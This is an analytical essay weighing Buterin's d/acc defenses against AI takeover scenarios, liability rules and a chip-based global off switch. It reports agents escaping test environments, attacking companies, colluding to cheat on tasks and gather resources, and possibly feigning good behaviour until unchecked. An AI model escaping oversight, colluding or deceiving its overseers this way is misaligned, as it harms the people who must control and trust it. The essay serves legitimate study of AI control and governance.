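Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, challenged a different premise, that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he asked people who expect this where the AI was that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down the riskiest virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses before the next disaster.

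The conspiracy-theory experiments show that AI could talk some people out of false beliefs as early as 2024. But Yudkowsky was asking about something people could use when they needed it, and a successful experiment is only a first step toward that. His question is worth asking about d/acc generally, because most people went without portable air filters and phishing-resistant keys even though both had existed for years. A commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would have prepared for a biological attack.

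Buterin would reply that AI in this scenario also speeds up installation, and that politicians and other key people can get tools before everyone else. That might work for an app, but installing filters in most of the world's buildings requires factories, electricians and owners willing to pay. The second-best AI has to get all of these while the leading AI may be trying to stop it.

The time available depends partly on how far behind the defenders are. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too big. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, though he doubted that any of them could delay long enough to make an AI trustworthy. Davidson thought six months was tolerable because a takeover would itself need years of physical construction. Either could be right, depending on how fast AI improves. A defender six months behind has half the attacker's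 ability if AI ability doubles every six months, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. In AISI's cyber tests, open models trail closed ones by several months.

More time before superintelligence would also help, as Kokotajlo agreed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the scenario's timeline, records that the forecasters later moved their dates back. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that codes better than the best engineers at AI companies was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Those estimates came before the advances of 2026, so Buterin can't safely count on the extra years. In November, Mowshowitz, posting as Zvi (2026) in *AI #195*, thought superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. Buterin wrote that month that anyone with more than medium confidence about where things are going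 is "totally crazy".

### Winning without a surprise attack

Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be messier than his scenario, which he had kept simple to save space. He could imagine something closer to a long war than a single decisive strike, but he still didn't think Buterin's argument held. By then the AI has the trust of its company and the American government, and its factories are producing robots and drones in the world's two largest economies, so France might lose the war even with an unhackable power grid.

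This is a serious problem for the three-route scheme. Each of its defenses stops a particular kind of attack, but none gives a country an army. Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first condition, local control of physical security, seems meant to answer the objection, because an AI that didn't control every police force and military unit would face armed opponents. He doubted that police could compete with the national military, but thought a government might buy AI from several companies and give different units different systems. Those systems could still all be misaligned and collude.

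Kokotajlo expected the United States to reject even that precaution because it would slow the race with China, officials would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was aligned, and the AI would be very good at lobbying. Buterin anticipated part of this when he warned that a dominant AI would probably become closely tied to the military, but he didn't explain how his preferred defenses would win a war against such an AI. His reluctance to build weapons makes this harder, because a d/acc program that leaves out military technology has to rely on someone else to provide it.

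In the most peaceful version of the objection, OpenBrain could become dominant through ordinary commerce, by buying its rivals or driving them out of business with better products. Secure computers and clean air wouldn't prevent that. Competition law and Buterin's support for public and open AI might, but they protect people by limiting how much power one company gets, and they have to work before it becomes dominant.

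Kokotajlo did agree with some of Buterin's policy advice. He, too, thought that making one dominant AI the only plan was dangerous and that blanket hostility to open source had become riskier. He preferred to govern advanced AI through an international agreement. He also preferred protecting potential victims where possible, but noted that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor isn't practical. For superintelligence, he thought the important thing was that the most powerful AIs at any given time be aligned, even if some weaker ones weren't.

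### Routes nobody has listed

Demski thought Buterin was wrong to refute the scenario one weapon at a time, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any people can describe in advance. Cody Albert, another commenter, said the scenario used a bioweapon because readers could easily picture it. People would have to think like a superintelligence to identify the method it would really use.

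This objection is hard to answer or weigh because no list of defenses could satisfy it. Buterin doesn't answer it directly in his essay. He could say that even a plan nobody has imagined must act on bodies, machines or minds. He could also say that some defenses, such as air filters and proofs about software, work even if the defenders don't know the plan, although an attacker can bypass both.

The cryptographic discoveries disclosed in December 2026 give the objection some support. Mowshowitz concluded from them that AI will gain abilities in ways people weren't considering, and that anyone who says AI will do only a fixed list of things is starting from a bad premise. But the discoveries fall under hacking, which was already one of the three routes on Buterin's list, so they are evidence that a known route can contain surprises, not that a fourth exists.

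Kokotajlo invited Buterin to settle some of this by writing his own version of the scenario, up to 2035, in which the defenses succeed. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the analyzers and when, because nobody could build them until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining the attempt. The request was fair. Buterin's essay shows that each weapon might fail, but a plan for defense also has to specify who does what in which year. A reader, Shanzson, took up the challenge for Buterin in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

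### What happened in 2026

Incidents with real AI agents then tested how quickly people notice and respond. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, agents began getting out of their test environments at OpenAI in May. There was much more activity online in June, and in July agents attacked other companies. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it had been worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building superintelligence, which shapes their account, but they link to reports from the companies and from outside investigators.

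Two to three months passed between the first escapes and the public disclosure. OpenAI may have noticed some of the activity sooner, so detection may have been faster than that. For d/acc, a delay in disclosure matters as much as a delay in detection, because a decentralized defense relies on hospitals, small companies and volunteers protecting themselves, and they can't respond to an incident that only one company knows about. Rules requiring prompt disclosure would help, which is a practical argument for the transparency Buterin supports.

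The incidents also make Finnveden's worry about collusion between AIs more plausible, since Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and get resources. But these agents came from one company, and rival companies' AIs might not trust each other enough to share a conquest.

Outside these incidents, defenders had some luck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, observed in late October that most of the important recent hacks had come from well-intentioned security testers, so there had been no major damage. He called this borrowed time. In one case, testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' software. Anthropic had some of the best flaw-finding AI in the world, but products it didn't control still left it exposed. A country trying to meet Buterin's second condition would have the same problem with thousands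 of suppliers.

In November, Zvi reported another rise in cyber incidents. Some were blamed on hurried patching, so defenders were at least responding. The October proofs for software libraries are more encouraging for Buterin's claim that secure code is possible. So far, events fit his view of what is technically possible better than his hopes for how soon people will use secure code.

### From today's agents to superintelligence

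None of these agents was superintelligent, so the incidents can't show whether people would survive one that was. A company that is slow to warn others about agents it can eventually understand and stop will also be slow to warn them about smarter agents, unless its procedures change. Catching today's agents is much weaker evidence about the future than that kind of failure, because a more capable agent might recognize the trap and behave well until it no longer had to. The known cases also include only those that somebody noticed.

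A comment under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* agrees that a period when mistakes can't kill everyone differs from one when they can, but argues that the two may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is reasonable for defenses whose strength comes from physics or mathematics. A lamp that destroys a virus works no matter who designed the virus, as long as the virus is vulnerable to the light. The analogy fails for monitoring, persuasion filters and other defenses that depend on outthinking the attacker, because an attacker is trying to break the defense. Success against a weak opponent is little evidence that they would work against a strong one that has studied them.

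Defenders can partly make up for this by testing each defense against the strongest AI they have, letting it cheat, and assuming that a future attacker will know the results. Such tests can find weaknesses before an enemy does, but they can't include an attacker smarter than any that exists. The first realistic test against superintelligence might therefore be a real attack, and if the defense failed, defenders might not get another chance.

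## What does d/acc propose if defenses cannot be ready in time?

Building defenses and testing them against increasingly strong AI takes years, and there may be few years left. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. The critics, from the AI safety community, expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence about three years after that. Counting from Buterin's reply in January 2025, those dates are about the start of 2028 and the start of 2031. The critics thought accelerating good technology would be a fine plan if there were 50 years to carry it out. On the shorter schedule, they argued, governments also have to slow down dangerous development, with rules strong enough to upset powerful people.

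Buterin says the regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence might be five years away, is legal liability. If that isn't strong enough, he would support an emergency cut in the world's AI computing power.

### Why most AI rules worry him

California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called it a threat to open source, because even Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold, but he came to think the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its time. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, though that figure overstates the fall in cost because it leaves out earlier research and experiments.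 Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also shifted costs from training to use, because they reasoned for longer about each answer.

Thresholds based on computation instead of dollars have a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold.

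Safety rules also tend to exempt the military, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Buterin expects companies that work closely with the military to be exempt too.

### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability lets people sue over damage, whatever technology caused it, so lawmakers don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. The parties usually considered for liability are users, developers and deployers (companies that offer an AI system as a service). Buterin would also hold liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe.

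Suppose a small company that finds medical appointments for its clients tells an AI agent to get the earliest slots it can. A cloud company runs the agent, using a model from an AI lab. The agent breaks into a university's neglected server to send more requests, and the flood takes down a hospital's booking system for two days, costing $10 million. Buterin has much larger disasters in mind, but the incentives are similar.

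Buterin would start by making the user liable, because the user decides what the AI does. Users who may have to pay for an agent's actions have a reason to choose AI that keeps responding to their wishes. He also thinks that placing liability near the point of use gives AI companies less reason to close their models or monitor their customers. But if the booking company has only $200,000, the hospital recovers 2% of its loss. Buterin replies that most of a lab's customers do have money and will demand products that don't expose them to lawsuits. That may lead to better products, but the hospital still wouldn't recover the rest of its loss.

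The cloud company and the lab can afford to pay, and both could have prevented the accident, the cloud company by capping the agent's requests and the lab by testing whether its model breaks into computers when a task gets difficult. If the model had open weights, the booking company might have run it without any deployer, and the lab couldn't have controlled the copy. Buterin accepts this gap because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. He likes the idea of a "tax" on control, which would require a company that controls its AI to use some of that control to prevent harm. Applied strictly, the tax would reward a lab for giving up the ability to stop misuse.

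The university shows why liability for owners appeals to him. Say that better security would cost $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such a break-in from 1% to 0.1%. If the university would lose only $500,000 of its own, the upgrade saves it an average of $4,500 a year and isn't worth buying. If it also has to pay for the hospital's loss, the saving is

0.009 × ($500,000 + $10,000,000) = $94,500

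and the upgrade is a bargain. But if a court splits the hospital's loss equally among the four parties, the university's saving falls to $27,000, and it again has no financial reason to act. Adding defendants makes it likelier that the victim gets paid, but it can leave each of them with too little reason to be careful.

Owner liability could also work against decentralization. A small clinic that can't afford insurance might move all its systems to one of the few giant cloud companies. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

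In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so under Buterin's proposal the first three kinds of liability would all fall on it. Hugging Face would owe money only if the agents had used its machines to do catastrophic harm to somebody else.

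Existing law covers parts of the scheme. In California, since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The booking company, the cloud company and the lab therefore couldn't use that defense, but the hospital would still have to prove the rest of its case, such as carelessness. In Europe, member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. Injured people won't need to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. Patients hurt by the outage might therefore have a claim, but the hospital wouldn't, because only individuals can claim under these rules. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

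Neither California's law nor the European one does what Buterin suggests for the university. American courts have rarely, if ever, made the owner of a hacked computer compensate the strangers the hacker attacked with it.

Liability is weakest against the disasters that worry the critics most. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, so that companies bear some of the cost of that risk in advance. Even this wouldn't apply to a military that its own government shields from lawsuits, as Buterin concedes.

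### How the soft pause would work

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A simple version would make owners register industrial AI hardware and verify its location, so that governments could find it and order it shut down. His more advanced version doesn't rely on anyone obeying an order:

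1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. It could hold the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
2. Each week, all three bodies sign a message authorizing that week.
3. The hardware's owner downloads the signatures. The trusted chip checks them and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. If even one body withholds its signature, all the hardware stops when the week runs out.

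The message doesn't name any device, so the same signatures work on every machine. An American president who wanted to keep a military data center running during a pause would need signatures that could also restart everyone else's data centers. The bodies might still give the signatures to one government in secret. To prevent that, Buterin suggests the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that someone has published the signatures on a blockchain.

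The scheme excludes laptops and phones. Buterin expects resistance to including them later, because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. Their exclusion is also why the cut in computing power is 90 to 99% instead of total. The percentage depends on how much of the world's computing power lies outside the scheme, so nobody chooses it during an emergency.

One drawback of the all-or-nothing design is the risk of accidental shutdown. If each of the three bodies independently signs on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year is about one in seven. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make an accidental shutdown far rarer, but then no single body could start a pause.

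The other drawback is that the switch can't exempt the agents that are finding software flaws and writing proofs, so a pause meant to give defenders time would take away most of their AI. Ansari describes a milder design from the research organization RAND, in which chips without a valid license run at 1% of their normal performance. This would produce the same 99% cut and leave a little capacity for urgent work, though nothing would ensure that owners used it for defense.

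### How much growth a cut would undo

If computing power multiplies by the same factor g every year, a cut that divides it by c takes the world back by

years = log c ÷ log g

The result depends on which growth rate applies. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *AI chips*, a more recent page from the research group Epoch AI, gave one-year growth of 2.6-fold for computing capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

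| Yearly growth | 90% cut undoes | 99% cut undoes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (computing capacity, November 2026) | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3-fold (round figure) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

The 2.6-fold rate is the best current figure for growth in raw computing power, but a poor guide to earlier years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A 90% cut in December 2026 would take the world back to about the middle of 2024. A 99% cut would probably take it back to late 2022 or early 2023, rather than the 4.8 years that a constant 2.6-fold rate implies.

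However, developers would keep the knowledge they had gained since. If better software triples what they can do with the same chips every year, total progress is 2.6 × 3, or 7.8-fold a year, and a 90% cut undoes only 1.1 years of it. Two more years of better software would let developers do nine times as much with the remaining chips, almost canceling the cut. Progress wouldn't stop during the pause, but it would presumably slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

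The end of the pause could be more dangerous than the beginning, because Buterin's switch stops chips from running but factories could keep making them. If total computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 6.8 times as large after two years. When the three bodies signed again, available computing power would jump within a week from 10% of its old level to 676%, a 68-fold rise. Governments would also need to limit chip production or switch chips back on gradually, which the signatures don't allow because they authorize every device at once.

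### Could manufacturers build the switch in time?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the scheme closest to Buterin's, in which each chip gets a limited budget of calculations that a central authority could renew or refuse to renew. This would allow a gradual restart, but the authority could also favor some owners over others, which Buterin wants to make impossible.

Neither system exists. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware and lists off switches among those that still need research and development. Requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can start gets the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would manage the keys or what happens when one party doesn't answer.

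Chips have enough space for built-in security controls. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a processor, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the processor needs. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once engineers add protection against tampering.

Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Chips already in use wouldn't have the switch, but their share of AI computing power shrinks each year as the total grows rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if chips never wore out.

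The formula for the cut also gives the waiting time. If every new chip has the switch and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, older chips fall to 10% of total computing power after 2.4 years and to 1% after 4.8. With development time included, a project that began in December 2026 could make a 90% cut possible between late 2030 and spring 2033, and a 99% cut possible in 2033 at the earliest. On the critics' schedule, superintelligence arrives in 2031.

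Attaching a device to existing hardware might be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that an add-on that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. A device that can stop a chip against its owner's wishes is presumably harder to make. Still, two or three years would fit the critics' timetable, so retrofitting looks like the only version of the soft pause that could be ready in time for the emergency it is meant to address.

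### What location checks can already do

Buterin's simpler version needs only registration and location checks, which are much closer to being usable. A server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal. The main weakness is that someone who extracts the key can install it in another machine near the server.

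According to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), engineers have demonstrated this with H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that such checks, backed by physical inspections, would be affordable and would give investigators leads on smugglers. It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

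American lawmakers have been debating a requirement of this kind. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to detect illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could implement tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

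*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defense act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for that act, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

Passing the Chip Security Act would give a soft pause only limited help. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee approved in March gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement and lets them choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The bill also covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, while Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United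 States. Buterin criticizes this kind of one-sided hardware control, in which a country monitors everyone but itself.

### Tampering and refusal

Anyone who owns a chip can take their time attacking it. Ansari expects companies to look for flaws in the software, and well-funded criminals to try tricks such as disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks a signature. Governments could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. They could do more damage by planting a back door while the chip is being designed or manufactured. Because perfect protection is unrealistic, Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering.

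A few altered chips wouldn't spoil a 90% cut, but it matters who has them. Suppose a country with 10% of the world's AI computing power, roughly China's share in Epoch AI's estimate, secretly keeps half of it running while everyone else cuts theirs to 1% of its previous level. That country would go from having about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States to having about seven times as much. A pause therefore greatly increases the reward for cheating, so each side needs strong evidence that the other has stopped. The random inspections Buterin suggests would have to find large hidden data centers quickly.

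Countries can also refuse to take part. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may fear relying on foreign technology that another country could cut off in a crisis, and describes its policy of promoting domestic chips even when this causes shortages. A chip with a foreign off switch would confirm that fear. Buterin would limit everyone equally, and he rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States should first gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Equal treatment gives China a better reason to join, but the United States would have to give up the most because it has the most computing power.

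American chip companies have reasons to resist too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports Nvidia's fear that tracking would make foreign customers trust it less, and points out that timing a chip's replies requires no back door. The soft pause is an off switch by design, so that reassurance wouldn't apply to it. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks could give hackers a new way in. Under Buterin's design, a hacker could stop the world's AI by disrupting one signatory for a week. Keeping chips running during a pause would require stealing the key of every body that had stopped signing, though that might be only one body.

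### Is a global off switch compatible with d/acc?

In an emergency, d/acc would rely on three central authorities, despite its distrust of central authority. Under Buterin's design, they can't read anyone's data, choose which company survives or exempt an army, and everyone can see when they stop signing. That gives them much less power than a licensing agency would have, and far less than authorities would have in the "freedom tag" society he rejects.

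But the power to stop everything is still considerable. Requiring all three signatures makes it harder to keep AI running despite a danger, but once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, any one of the three bodies could threaten to withhold its signature unless it got what it wanted. Buterin doesn't name the bodies or explain who would appoint their leaders. His complaint about the World Health Organization's handling of Covid is a reason to doubt that an international body would recognize when to withhold its signature.

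The soft pause therefore conflicts with decentralization, even though it treats everyone alike. Buterin can defend it as a temporary exception, and he calls both the pause and liability stopgaps. The exception is easier to justify if the treaty that creates it has an expiry date and a rule for when the bodies may stop signing. Buterin proposes no expiry date, and on when to stop signing he says only that the trigger would be warning signs of near-superintelligent AI risking catastrophic damage.

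### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's leaders moved toward a related idea in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international body able to slow frontier development in their company plan, *Built for broad benefit*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, as Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

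On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

These limits would apply to what a model can do, so a lab couldn't avoid them by training more cheaply, and hospitals could keep using existing models. They also wouldn't require new chips, so they would be much faster to adopt than Buterin's switch. But they depend on labs agreeing to them and reporting honestly, while the switch would work even on a lab that broke its agreement.

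Buterin's scheme has no rule for when the three bodies should stop signing. An agreed limit could also supply one, if the bodies promised to stop only when a lab exceeded the limit without adequate safeguards. They would then need a measure that labs couldn't manipulate. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.
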